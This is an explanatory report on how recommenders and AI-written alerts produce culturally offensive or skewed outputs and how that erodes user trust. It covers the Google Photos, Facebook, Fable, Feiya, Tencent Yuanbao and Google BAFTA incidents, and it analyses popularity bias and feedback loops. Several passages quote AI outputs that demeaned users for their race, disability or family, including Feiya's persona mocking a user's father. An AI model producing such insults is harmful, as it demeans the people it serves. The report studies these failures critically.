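# Culturally insensitive and skewed AI recommendations: effects on user trust and platform reputation

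## What are offensive and skewed recommendations, and what does it mean to lose trust in a platform?

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as stories in a news app, videos in a social feed, products in a shop or songs on a streaming service. Many recommenders also write some of the text that accompanies an item, such as its headline or phone alert. An offensive output is a single recommendation, label or message that demeans a group or ignores what its members find hurtful. Skew is a systematic tendency across many recommendations to favour or disfavour a culture, group or viewpoint, and it can exist even if no single item offends anyone. Both can reduce users' trust in a company and damage its reputation among people who have never opened the app.

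### How a news app chooses what to show

A news app might hold 100,000 recent stories and have only a fraction of a second to fill a reader's screen. It can't examine every story carefully in that time, so it narrows them down in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a teaching page for software developers, describes three common stages: candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. The way the app presents the selected stories is a fourth stage.

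1. Gathering candidates. Several fast, rough programs each nominate some stories. One might propose whatever is popular in the reader's city, another stories like those she finished last week. At YouTube, according to Google, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands.
2. Scoring. A slower and more precise model estimates how likely the reader is to open or finish each remaining story. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the score as s(u, i, c), where u is the user, i the item and c the context, such as the time of day, the place or the device. The same story can therefore score differently for the same person at breakfast and at midnight.
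3. Ordering. The app sorts the stories by score and then re-ranks them, which means reordering the list to meet some further goal. It may drop what the reader has said she dislikes, lift newer stories or mix in variety. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists making money among the usual goals, next to diversity and fairness.
4. Presenting. The app gives each story a headline, a picture and perhaps a label or summary, and it may push one story to the reader's phone as an alert.

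Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more, now write some of the text readers see at the presenting step. Google Discover, the personalised feed on Android home screens, puts AI-written headlines on stories that several outlets have covered, which Google calls trending topics. The card shows one outlet's picture and links to its article, so readers may blame that outlet for a headline its editors never approved, as Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) points out. One such headline said the US had reversed a ban on foreign drones, but the PCMag article it accompanied reported the opposite, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

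Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, also uses a language model to write its alerts. Its engineers Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *PushGen* that people could write alerts for only a few thousand videos a day, whereas the model serves hundreds of millions of users daily. Most notification software in use still fills templates, dropping a name or a product into a fixed sentence, according to Agrawal's survey *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026). Alerts can be offensive even when no language model is involved. Google said that AI played no part in its February 2026 news alert that spelled out a racial slur, according to TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for ‘Sinners’ News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026).

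The four steps are best understood as tasks, because one model can now do several of them. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model built at Kuaishou that generates a code for a video the user may like and can then write the alert text to go with it. Such models are hard to trace, which Lin and colleagues call an obstacle to deployment. It also makes it harder to explain afterwards why an insulting item went out.

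### One insult, or a tilt across thousands of items

A single offensive output can cause harm by itself, while skew appears only across many outputs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) makes this distinction for language models, calling the first instance harm and the second distributional harm. A slur is an instance harm. The words "he was a doctor" hurt nobody, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender, when nothing in the context calls for it, may do distributional harm.

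Recommenders produce the second kind of harm too. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Pinterest, cites an experiment on a conversational recommender built on a language model. In that experiment, names associated with the Black community tended to lower the price range of the restaurants the system suggested. A single suggestion of a cheap restaurant would not be identifiable as an insult.

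A screenshot is close to complete evidence of an offensive output, but it is almost no evidence of skew. Suppose Nigerian outlets publish 10% of the stories that would suit our breakfast reader, and the app shows her 20 stories each morning. If the app picked at random from the suitable stories, she would still see nothing from Nigeria on about 12% of mornings (0.9 to the power of 20). But if she saw none in 500 stories, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Researchers therefore measure skew over many sessions, for example by exposure share, which is the fraction of all recommendation slots that goes to items from a given group or culture.

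More accurate scoring would not remove every skew. Readers look mostly at the top of a list, so a tiny difference in score can become a large difference in attention. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that this would happen even if every score were exactly right. One common skew is popularity bias, in which a recommender shows already popular items too often. According to *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), its harms include amplifying dominant cultural norms and possibly weakening a group's sense of belonging.

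A company that removes offensive outputs can leave the skew in place or make it worse. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that had to follow a rule against stereotypes. Sparrow could obey the rule perfectly, never disparaging women as scientists, and still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. The paper also cites earlier findings outside dialogue that measures against toxic text can increase distributional harm, which includes this kind of skew. A news app that blocked every story containing an ethnic slur could have the same problem, because it would also block much of the reporting on racism.

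Users are also bad at noticing skew. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, found that they spoke about gender representation only in general terms, and concluded that platforms cannot rely on user feedback alone to find such problems. Users can also perceive skew where there is none. Perceived bias is a user's belief that a system treats groups or views unequally, whether or not measurements support that belief, and it can reduce trust in a platform even when an outside test would find no skew.

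### Why the recipient and the moment matter

A hypothetical food app might send "Hungry? Treat yourself to lunch" at noon. Most users wouldn't mind, but a Muslim user fasting for Ramadan may find it careless, even if the same message wouldn't bother them two months later. If the company tried to fix this by guessing users' religion from their names, it might send a Ramadan greeting to an Arab Christian, who could be insulted by the guess even though the message is friendly.

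Herlihy and colleagues formalize this structure. Each user has sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity, gender or age. The platform observes only some of them and may infer others, wrongly or by accident. The user judges the recommendations by her own intentions, which the platform can only estimate. Harm may follow when the inferred attributes differ from the true ones and the recommendations rely heavily on the inference. So nobody can be sure an item is inoffensive just by reading it, although some items, such as slurs, will offend nearly everywhere.

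Recommendations can also upset people for reasons other than culture. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) mention that YouTube repeatedly showed fertility advertisements to infertile women who had tried to opt out. The team also collected votes from a website where viewers record whether a film contains any of 137 potentially upsetting topics, from blood to the death of a parent. For about 96% of the film and topic pairs that received votes, at least three quarters of voters agreed. Some pairs may have had few votes, but people seem to agree fairly well about what a film contains. They differ over whether they mind it, so Kovacs and colleagues want platforms to let users avoid such content rather than ban it.

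A poor recommendation matters more in an alert, which interrupts users without being requested, than in a feed, where it appears among dozens of others. Lin and colleagues say that a misaligned alert risks directly provoking dissatisfaction.

Complaints are also hard to check because results vary by user and place. In August 2026 the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra entered the query "am alone with a muslim" and reproduced an anti-Muslim answer in Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results. Similar queries about Christians and Hindus did not give him the same kind of answer, but other people reported harmful answers for other religions and identities. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, attributes the differences to place, time and user, and possibly to random choice among the model's candidate answers. A recommender's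 output varies in the same ways and is harder to check, because an outsider has no query to repeat.

### Trust, reputation and how to measure them

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system or company without being able to check it. The breakfast reader cannot read the 99,980 stories that her app left out, so she has to decide whether to rely on its selection without seeing them. Reputation is what the public, advertisers and investors think of a company, and it includes the opinions of people who never saw the error. For example, Google said that only a small number of users received the slur alert, but the story still reached readers in India through NDTV's *Google "Deeply Sorry" After Notification For BAFTA Uses N-Word* (2026).

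A definition of lost trust also needs to specify what the user no longer trusts, which could be a product, a company or AI in general. Someone who sees an insulting headline in Discover might switch off Discover but keep her Gmail account, having lost trust only in the product. She might decide that Google as a company is careless. Or she might conclude that AI should not write headlines for anyone, and trust a rival's app less even though it has done nothing wrong. A survey that asks people whether they trust AI cannot distinguish between these cases.

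Researchers and companies use a handful of measures, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey scales | Agreement with statements such as "I can rely on this app" | Whether people act on their answers |
| Continued use | Visits, reading time, taps on alerts | People who stay out of habit or for want of an alternative |
| Muted alerts and uninstalls | Users who withdraw | Their reasons, and angry users who remain |
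| Brand attitude | How favourably people, including non-users, view the company | Which event changed their view |
| Share price | What investors expect the company to earn | Harm to a group too small to affect profits |

No single row can replace the others. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, observe that only surveys and other user studies can capture opinions about a list of recommendations, while anyone with the system's output can count what appears in it. They also point out that recommenders affect people who never interact with the system, and those people don't appear in usage logs. According to Bie and colleagues, low-quality alerts often lead users to mute notifications or delete the app, so withdrawal is a real but late signal. Taps are the most misleading measure. Agrawal warns that a message can get a high click rate through manipulative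 framing, and a shocking alert could plausibly do so too, in which case engagement would rise on the same day the alert embarrassed the company.

### Why rare errors are still frequent

Daily alert volumes on platforms such as Kuaishou, TikTok and Douyin run from millions to billions, Bie and colleagues report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform sends 500 million alerts a day and that one in ten million is offensive:

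500,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 50 offensive alerts a day, or 18,250 a year.

Testing before launch would almost certainly miss a fault this rare. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen alerts, they would have about a 0.1% chance of finding even one offensive example.

Ordinary satisfaction figures would also miss an insulting alert. Lin and colleagues report that in the live test of Kuaishou's new system, which covered about 150 million users, the rate at which users registered a dislike after tapping an alert fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. The lower rate still means 3,300 dislikes per ten million, so a single dislike caused by an insult would not change the figure at the third decimal place. A person insulted by the wording may also never tap the alert, in which case the measure would not count them.

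The errors behind the average of 50 a day may also arrive in batches, because a platform often sends the same text to many phones. If each offensive text went to 10,000 people, the same error rate would produce one incident every 200 days. If one person in a thousand who received an offensive alert posted a screenshot, the platform would face a new screenshot about every 20 days, and each could reach millions of people beyond the original recipients.

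## How does a recommender come to output something offensive?

An insulting label or message reaches a user only if one part of a system produces it and every later check lets it through. In the best-documented cases, this happened in five ways. A classifier attached the wrong label to a picture or video. Software inferred a label from the text of web pages. A language model with a playful persona joked about someone's identity. A model failed to account for what a phrase means in a particular culture. A filter missed the kind of text it was designed to block. Most of the incidents combined at least two of these failures.

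Facebook's topic prompt and Google's news alert came from recommenders, so they are direct evidence. Fable, a social reading app, has a feed of individual book recommendations, according to Publishers Weekly's *As Fable Grows, the Mobile Book Club Platform Adds Personalization Features*. But the text that offended its users described books they had already read. Google Photos, which sorts people's own pictures, and Feiya, a Chinese accounting app, aren't recommenders, but they use the kinds of image classifiers and language models that recommenders use.

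### Wrong labels on pictures and videos

A recommender needs information about what a video shows to predict who might like it. Titles and tags often leave that out, so platforms use classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples. For each new image, a classifier estimates the probability that each label it has learned applies, and the software attaches a label if its probability is high enough. The classifier learns what a graduation or a gorilla looks like from its examples, not from written rules, and it tends to be less accurate for kinds of images that were scarce among them.

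Google Photos produced the best-known error of this type. On June 28, 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, found that the app had started sorting his pictures by content, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had recognised his brother's graduation, but it had also filed pictures of Alciné and a female friend, both Black, under "Gorillas".

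Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that about two hours later Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, and a couple of hours after that he wrote that a fix was in the works. Google told reporters it was "appalled" (BBC News, *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*). Google attributed the mis-tagging to having too few photos of Black people in its training data, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

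In remarks quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google racist blunder*, Zunger said Google had previously had trouble with people of all races being tagged as dogs, for similar reasons. Labelling a Black person an ape and labelling a white man a dog are nearly the same classification error, since both confuse a person with an animal, but only the first repeats a comparison racists have made for centuries. Zunger said Google was working to recognise dark-skinned faces better and to be more careful about the words the app could attach to photos of people. Google would have needed that care even if its classifier had been equally accurate for every skin colour.

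A small calculation shows why some labels need special treatment. Suppose a correct label is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and the classifier gives the label a probability p of being right. Showing the label is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (b + c).

If a wrong label does as much harm as a correct one does good, the app should show the label whenever p, the probability that it is correct, is above 0.5. That threshold may be about right for telling a muffin from a cupcake. If a wrong label does 10,000 times as much harm, p has to exceed about 0.9999. A classifier's probabilities are rarely reliable to four decimal places, particularly for faces of a kind that was rare in its training data, so the safe choice is never to show the label.

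Google removed the labels gorilla, chimp, chimpanzee and monkey from Google Photos, and they were still missing more than two years later, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*. PetaPixel reported that The New York Times found in 2023 that the app still could not find gorillas.

Six years after Google's error, Facebook made a similar one in a recommender. Facebook asked people who had watched a Daily Mail video whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The video, which the Daily Mail uploaded to Facebook in June 2020, was titled "White man calls cops on black men at marina". It showed a confrontation between a white man and a group of Black men celebrating a birthday, followed by an unrelated clip of police arresting a Black tenant at his own home.

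One of those viewers alerted Darci Groves, a former content design manager at Facebook. On September 2, 2021, she posted a screenshot on Twitter, called the prompt "egregious" and asked her former colleagues to escalate it. Facebook apologised the next day. It told reporters it had disabled the entire topic-recommendation feature to investigate, according to AFP's *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'* (2021). BBC News' *Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'* quotes a company representative who called the prompt "an algorithmic error" that did not reflect the content of the video.

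The mistake probably began before the recommender's four steps of gathering, scoring, ordering and presenting items. Some component had labeled the video with a topic, and the prompt then showed that topic to viewers. Platforms store labels like this for vast numbers of videos, but users see few of them. If Facebook had used the label only for ranking, it might have recommended the video to people who like wildlife, and nobody outside the company would have known why.

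In its first statements, Facebook did not say whether the images, the title or something else had misled the system. It also did not explain the timing. The video had been online for more than a year when Groves complained, so either the prompt was rare or new, or earlier viewers had seen it and failed to get anyone's attention.

Humans are primates, as the AFP story notes, so the label was biologically accurate, and a reviewer who checked topic labels only for literal accuracy might have let it pass. It was insulting because of the history of comparing Black people to apes. Facebook would have had to design its tests deliberately to account for that history, and it had at least one clear reason to do so, since the Google Photos case had been public since 2015.

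### Jokes about who the reader is

Fable used an OpenAI language model to write a short description of each reader for their profile, according to Lit Hub's *Fable's AI-generated end-of-year reading summaries veered into bigotry*. Fable's head of product, Chris Gallello, said the model was supposed to turn the descriptions of the books a person had read into a "fun sentence or two" (*Fable, a book app, makes changes after offensive AI messages*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times). Fable told users who complained that the summaries were meant to "playfully roast your taste" (Hershberger, 2025, *Fable App Generated Bigoted Reader Summaries*).

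Tiana Trammell, a reader in Detroit, had been using the app since October 2024. Around Christmas she read holiday books and received holiday-themed summaries. Then she finished three books by Black authors, and on December 29 she found a summary that praised her for diving into "the heart of Black narratives" and "leaving mainstream stories gasping for air", and ended with "Don't forget to surface for the occasional white author, okay?"

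Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Fable asked for jokes about race. The request for a roast was probably enough. A roast needs a target, and the obvious one is whatever stands out in the reader's list of books. If she has just finished three murder mysteries, a model might joke that she reads too many of them and suggest a book in which everyone survives. If the three books are by Black authors, the same harmless formula becomes an insult, because it produces a recommendation to read white authors instead.

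The resulting sentence also contained assumptions that a human editor might have caught. It placed Black stories outside the mainstream, which angered people who saw the screenshot. It implied that reading white authors was a duty, although publishers already print a disproportionate number of them. Trammell also told the Times that the summary presumed she read nothing from outside her own race.

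Trammell shared the summary with her book club, and other users then posted their own. One person who had read books about people with disabilities was told that those choices "could earn an eye-roll from a sloth". Another reader was asked whether he was ever in the mood for "a straight, cis white man's perspective". Kim Marsh Allee, Fable's head of community, said two users had received summaries that the company found completely unacceptable. The press had quoted three summaries, so Fable either was counting only the worst or did not yet have a full count.

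Fable changed its fix within days. It first replied under Trammell's post that a team would work on the problem. The Daily Dot's *‘What the actual what?’* (2025) reports that on January 2, 2025, Gallello apologised in a video and announced that Fable would tell users that AI wrote the summaries, let them opt out, add buttons to rate each summary and remove the "playfulness" from the model. Many commenters replied that Fable should drop the AI or that they were leaving. The next day Allee said Fable was removing every feature that used AI, including the summaries and the year-end reading wraps.

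By then Trammell had deleted the app. According to The Daily Dot, she did so after learning from the video that AI had written the summary and that Fable meant to keep using AI. She had usually enjoyed the feature before. Fable therefore lost her as a user at least partly because of its first proposed fix. She did not think an option to complain about future insults resolved the problem.

### A taboo that the model could describe but did not respect

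Feiya's listing on an app directory, Mergeek's *飞鸭记账*, advertises an "AI virtual lover" that chats with users while they record their spending. One of the characters is a little duck in a version called *aojiao*, a stock type from Japanese and Chinese fiction who acts prickly but is affectionate underneath.

In spring 2026 a user told this character about spending 159 yuan on clothes for their father. The app recorded the purchase, and the character asked whether the colour would make the neighbours think the user had bought him *shouyi*, the clothes in which Chinese families dress the dead. For many Chinese people, linking a living parent with burial clothes comes close to wishing him dead. The user asked whether the character knew what *shouyi* were. The character asked whom the user was trying to curse, then repeated that the father's blue and white shirt did look like them. When the user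 objected again, the character called them too stupid to tell colours apart.

The exchange suggests that such errors do not always come from missing cultural knowledge. The model used the word "curse" in its second reply, so its training text had evidently linked burial clothes with ill will. The model could make that link when the user asked about it, but nothing made it do so before commenting on a gift. Adding more Chinese text to the training data might therefore change very little on its own. Feiya's problem seems to have been a persona that encouraged rudeness, with no limit on the subjects it could be rude about.

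The user posted screenshots and said they were too angry to speak. On May 6, Feiya's customer service blamed a flaw in the wording of AI replies and said technicians had fixed it. On its official account, the company blamed a "hallucination", the usual term for output that a model makes up, and denied any human malice. The term partly fits, because the model invented a colour the user had never mentioned, but it does not explain the insult. That afternoon Feiya published a formal apology, in which it attributed the incident entirely to its own failure to control the model's limits and accepted full responsibility.

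A journalist who entered the same purchase several times that day got only mild replies, such as a compliment on the father's eye for a bargain. The fix may have worked, or the insult may simply not have come up again, because language models usually choose among possible replies at random. If the insult had appeared once in a thousand replies, ten attempts would have had about a 1% chance of reproducing it even without a fix.

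The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and uses AI to write the descriptions. Its entry on Feiya, *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress*, mentions membership cancellations as well as complaints. The cancellations remain unconfirmed, so they shouldn't count as evidence that Feiya lost customers over the insult.

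A teasing persona makes insults more likely, but models can produce them without one. On the eve of Chinese New Year in 2026, a user asked Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao for a festive image with a greeting, and it replaced the greeting with an obscenity about his mother, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). Tencent attributed the insult to abnormal output over several rounds of changes.

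### A slur inferred from web pages

At the BAFTA film awards in London on February 22, 2026, John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette's syndrome, involuntarily shouted the N-word while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were on stage. Google later sent some users an alert for a Hollywood Reporter article about the aftermath, headlined "How the Tourette's Fallout Unfolded at the BAFTA Film Awards". Beneath the link, Google invited readers to "see more on" the slur, which it spelled out in full.

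Instagram user Danny Price posted a screenshot of a Google news alert, writing in the caption, "What an interesting Black History month this has turned out to be" (Winston, 2026, *Google apologises for news alert about BAFTAs racial slur*). Google apologised on Tuesday, February 24, and said it had removed the alert from users' devices. It also promised "improved guardrails" for its notification systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage*.

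Google said its systems had recognised a euphemism for the slur on several web pages and had mistakenly put the slur itself into the alert, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word*. Software that groups news by topic has to work out when different phrases, such as "the Big Apple" and "New York", refer to the same thing, and an alert offering more stories on that topic needs one name for it. A program like this might replace every variant with a standard name. This works well for cities, but it would replace a euphemism with the word the writers were trying to avoid.

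This reconstruction fits Google's statement, but the company has not described the software in that much detail. NDTV, relaying a BBC report, gives a slightly different account in which Google's tools found the slur itself in multiple online reports and used it to describe the story. A check on the source pages could have caught a copied slur, but if the software expanded a euphemism, those pages might have contained nothing for a filter to find, and only a check on the finished alert would have worked.

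Google also said that its safety filters "did not properly trigger", without saying why. A filter may have checked the text before the substitution, or it may have made an exception for news about racism. Either way, the alert went out only because the system chose its words badly and the filter did not stop it.

In an earlier incident in May 2015, people who typed the N-word with "house" or "king" into Google Maps got directions to the White House, as Courquet-Lesaulnier recalls in *If It Wasn't AI, Who Put the N-Word in Google's Push Alert?* Barack Obama was president at the time, and the most likely explanation is that Google's software had picked up the association from racist comments online.

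### Did it matter whether AI wrote the alert?

Early reports described the Google alert as AI-generated. Deadline, which broke the story, added a clarification after Google told it that the error "did not involve AI". The correction spread less widely than the original claim. Engadget's *Google sent an AI-generated push alert that included a racial slur* (2026) still had that headline in August 2026. The AI-written description in OECD's *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* also attributes the alert to AI, which is why the monitor classed it as an AI incident. A count of AI failures based on such a database would include this one.

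Google's denial is hard to check from outside, and it depends partly on how AI is defined. Many people would count software that links a euphemism to its meaning as AI, even if no language model wrote the alert. Google presumably meant only that no generative model wrote it.

Whether AI was involved seems to have mattered little to the people the alert insulted. Price's caption did not mention AI. Courquet-Lesaulnier argues in her editorial that the correction makes Google look worse, if anything, because people designed, reviewed and deployed the system. She asks, "If it wasn't AI, then who exactly wrote it," and whether anyone would face consequences. She is also unimpressed by Google's point that only a "very small subset" of users received the alert, since for a company of Google's size that could still be a million people.

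Many of Fable's users were offended by the use of AI itself, apart from the racist sentence. "Since you use AI, I won't be using Fable," one wrote under Gallello's video. Some objected that an app for book lovers should pay human writers. Such users might have left even over a polite summary, once they knew AI had written it.

So the origin of an insult probably affects what people demand more than it affects how insulted they feel. Fable's critics could ask the company to remove its AI, and it did. Google's critics had no comparable feature to name, so they asked who was responsible. Calling something an AI failure also changes which other failures people connect with it. Engadget compared the alert to Apple's AI notifications, which had wrongly reported that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Readers of that comparison might conclude that AI should not write alerts. But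 these comments come from a few angry people and journalists, so they can't show how most recipients felt about the alert or how many heard about the correction.

### Why a banned-word list stops some insults and misses others

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words the software must never output. It is fast, takes little compute and is easy to check. It works best for words that are offensive in almost any context, but is bad at catching insults made by combining ordinary words.

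| Output | Would a blocklist stop it? | What else it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| The slur in Google's alert | Yes, if it checks the finished text | Quotations in reporting on racism |
| "Gorillas" in Google Photos | Yes | Correct labels on photos of gorillas |
| "Primates" on Facebook | Only if someone had thought to add the word | Prompts about real wildlife videos |
| Burial clothes in Feiya | Only if someone had thought to add the word | Replies to a user who is paying for a funeral |
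| "The occasional white author" in Fable | No, because every word is ordinary | Most descriptions of books about race, if the list included "white" |

The last row is the hardest case. The summary insulted a Black reader, though its individual words were respectful. One reader pointed out that Fable's model had even followed the current style convention of capitalizing "Black" but not "white" in it. Fable had filters for offensive language and offensive topics, according to Gallello, but neither stopped the summary.

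Removing a word also doesn't fix the weakness in the classifier that produced it. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes how, in 2020, the organisation found that a Google image-labelling service had labelled an infrared thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun". In a nearly identical picture with lighter skin, the label was "electronic device", Courquet-Lesaulnier writes. "Gun" isn't an offensive word, and a labelling service that could never use it would be much less useful. The label is offensive only because of the hand's skin colour, so a filter would have to compare results for different skin colours to find the problem.

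A company can replace the word list with a second model that judges the meaning of each message. This model could in principle recognise the Fable joke, but it will also block some harmless text. Suppose the invented platform's software drafts 5,000 offensive alerts among its 500 million a day, and the filter catches 99% of the offensive ones. Fifty still go out. If the filter also blocks one in a thousand harmless alerts, the platform loses about 500,000 of them a day, or roughly 100 for each offensive alert it stops. A stricter filter would catch some of the remaining 50 but block even more harmless alerts.

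One Fable user suggested having professional copywriters write a limited number of summaries instead, and approving them all before any reader saw one. This would prevent the app from showing sentences that nobody at the company had read, but software would still have to match readers to summaries and could send an acceptable sentence to the wrong person. For example, a line teasing someone for always reading the same kind of book is harmless to a fan of murder mysteries but might offend Trammell.

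Fable could also have told its model never to mention race, disability or sexuality. That would have prevented the summaries that caused the complaints, but readers whose books were mostly about those subjects would have received vaguer summaries than readers of thrillers, or none at all. The feature would have worked less well for readers of Black authors than for almost everyone else, even though no single summary would have been offensive.

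## How does a feed become skewed, and do audits confirm what users suspect?

A feed can become skewed even when every part of the recommender works as intended. Recommenders learn from records of what people watched, read or rated, and those records cover some items much better than others. The recommender shows the well-covered items more often, people respond to what they see, and their responses become new training data.

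Users often suspect something more deliberate, such as a hidden rule that suppresses posts by people like them. Audits, which are systematic outside tests of what a recommender shows, have found political tilts on TikTok and X. But a careful test of suspected political suppression on TikTok in 2026 found no sign of a large effect. The audits examined live feeds, while the research on popularity bias described here tested recommendation algorithms on stored ratings.

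### How uneven data becomes uneven exposure

A small share of items attracts most of the data. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* that about 20% of the films in MovieLens, a set of film ratings often used to test recommenders, have around 65% of the ratings. The average film in this popular group has about seven times as many ratings as the average film outside it. A model trained on these ratings has many examples of who likes a blockbuster and very few of who likes an obscure documentary, so it learns mainly what makes blockbusters appealing and recommends them too often.

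Popular films also get better ratings. People mostly rate things they enjoyed, so high ratings outnumber low ones. Mansoury and colleagues found that this surplus of high ratings is greatest among popular items. When they reduced the surplus in a simulation without changing how many ratings popular films had, the recommendations became more evenly spread across the catalogue.

The people who lose most from popularity bias are those with unusual tastes. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, summarises tests on music, film and anime data. In each dataset, the researchers divided 3,000 users into three equal groups according to how much they liked popular items. They then calculated each group's popularity lift:

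popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in the group's history) ÷ average popularity of items in the group's history.

Lift measures how much more popular a group's recommendations are, on average, than the items the group already chose. With one common algorithm, which recommends what similar users liked, lift was 64% for the film viewers with the least mainstream tastes and 20% for those with the most mainstream tastes. The gap was wider for anime, at 74% for the least mainstream viewers and 8% for the most mainstream.

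The algorithm also predicted niche film viewers' ratings slightly less accurately, with an average error of 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.72 for mainstream viewers. Music was an exception in that the mainstream groups had the higher lift. Kowald attributes this to the measure, which counts an artist once even if a listener plays that artist every day.

These groups differ in taste rather than nationality, but the same process could easily produce a cultural skew. Suppose a music app has nine million American listeners and one million Portuguese ones. Each country has the same number of songs, and everyone plays only songs from home. The average American song would get nine times as many plays as the average Portuguese song. A recommender that favoured popular songs would then push Portuguese listeners towards American music, even though nobody had shown any interest in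 foreign songs.

Recommending what is already popular can also prolong older inequalities. Female artists have long been underrepresented in music, and a recommender that favours popular artists reinforces this, according to *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*. Since platforms usually pay creators by how much people consume their work, an artist who loses exposure also loses income.

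### How much exposure is too little?

Exposure share is simple to calculate. If 80 of 1,000 slots go to Brazilian songs, their share is 8%. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* writes the share of a single item as

φ(i) = ŝ(i) ÷ Σ ŝ(j),

where ŝ(i) is the number of times the system recommended item i and the sum covers every item in the catalogue. Adding up φ for all the Brazilian songs gives the exposure share of the group.

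Deciding what to compare the 8% with is harder. Suppose Brazilian songs make up 20% of the catalogue but only 5% of what people play. The app then shows too few of them relative to the catalogue but too many relative to what people play. A listener who plays Brazilian songs half the time would find 8% far too low, whatever the average is.

A comparison with the catalogue can mislead because anyone can enlarge a group's share of it by uploading thousands of songs that nobody wants to hear. A comparison with past plays avoids this problem, but past plays partly reflect past recommendations. If the app had hidden Brazilian music for years, listeners would have played little of it, so continuing to hide it would appear to match their tastes.

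The Antisemitism Research Center, part of an advocacy group called the Combat Antisemitism Movement, sampled 1,960 Instagram videos from accounts that post short clips and classed 92 of them, or 4.7%, as antisemitic. Lempkowicz (2026) reports in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral* that those videos were nearly seven times as likely as other content to be among an account's most viewed. But views depend on what people choose to watch and share as well as on what Instagram recommends, so the figure can't show how much of the difference came from the recommender.

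### How a small lead grows

Imagine an app that recommends songs from two countries, A and B, and retrains its recommender every week on what people played. Country A has 60% of the exposure and B has 40%. Suppose that each country's exposure next week is proportional to the square of its share this week:

A's next share = 60² ÷ (60² + 40²) = 3,600 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 69%.

B falls to 31%. The same calculation gives A about 84% and B 16% the following week, then 96% and 4% the week after. Nobody's taste has changed, and A's songs are no better than at the start.

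The square is an invented rule, but it represents a real effect. Songs that the app shows more often get more plays, and a ranker that counts plays will move them nearer the top of the list, where each appearance attracts more attention, so the two advantages multiply. A loop makes a skew worse only if some step rewards the leader more than proportionally. If next week's exposure were proportional to this week's share, the split would stay at 60/40. If exposure followed the square root, the split would narrow to about 55/45 in a week.

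The first lead can also be an accident. Under the same rule, a split of 51/49 becomes about 93/7 after six weeks. An auditor at that point might look for a reason why the app favors country A, but the only reason would be a slightly better first week.

Real feeds change less neatly because new songs arrive, people search for music themselves, and many apps deliberately include some unfamiliar items. If this app set aside a fifth of its slots and always divided them equally between the countries, the original 60/40 split would settle at about 89/11 instead of approaching 100/0. That is still a large skew, but country B would keep getting enough plays for the app to detect whether its songs became more popular.

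### Why users suspect a hidden rule

People who post on a platform can't see any of this, so many of them build theories from their own view counts. A common theory is that they have been shadow banned, meaning the platform has reduced their visibility without telling them.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a representative US survey from 2022 on how users diagnosed their own shadow bans. Most often, users noticed a drop in engagement (44%) or checked from a second account whether their posts were visible (42%). On TikTok, users' theories about shadow bans are often about identity. Drawing on earlier research, including a 2021 study by Karizat and colleagues, Ibrahim and Girmay describe creators who conclude that the platform suppresses content tied to marginalised groups. These creators then change what they post, both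 to test the theory and to avoid the suspected penalty.

Users can reasonably suspect that a platform is suppressing their posts. Platforms increasingly limit the distribution of "borderline" posts instead of removing them, so a user whose posts lose reach may never get a notice. TikTok delivers most views through its For You feed, which shows videos to people who don't follow the creator, so a video's audience can shrink suddenly even if the creator hasn't lost any followers.

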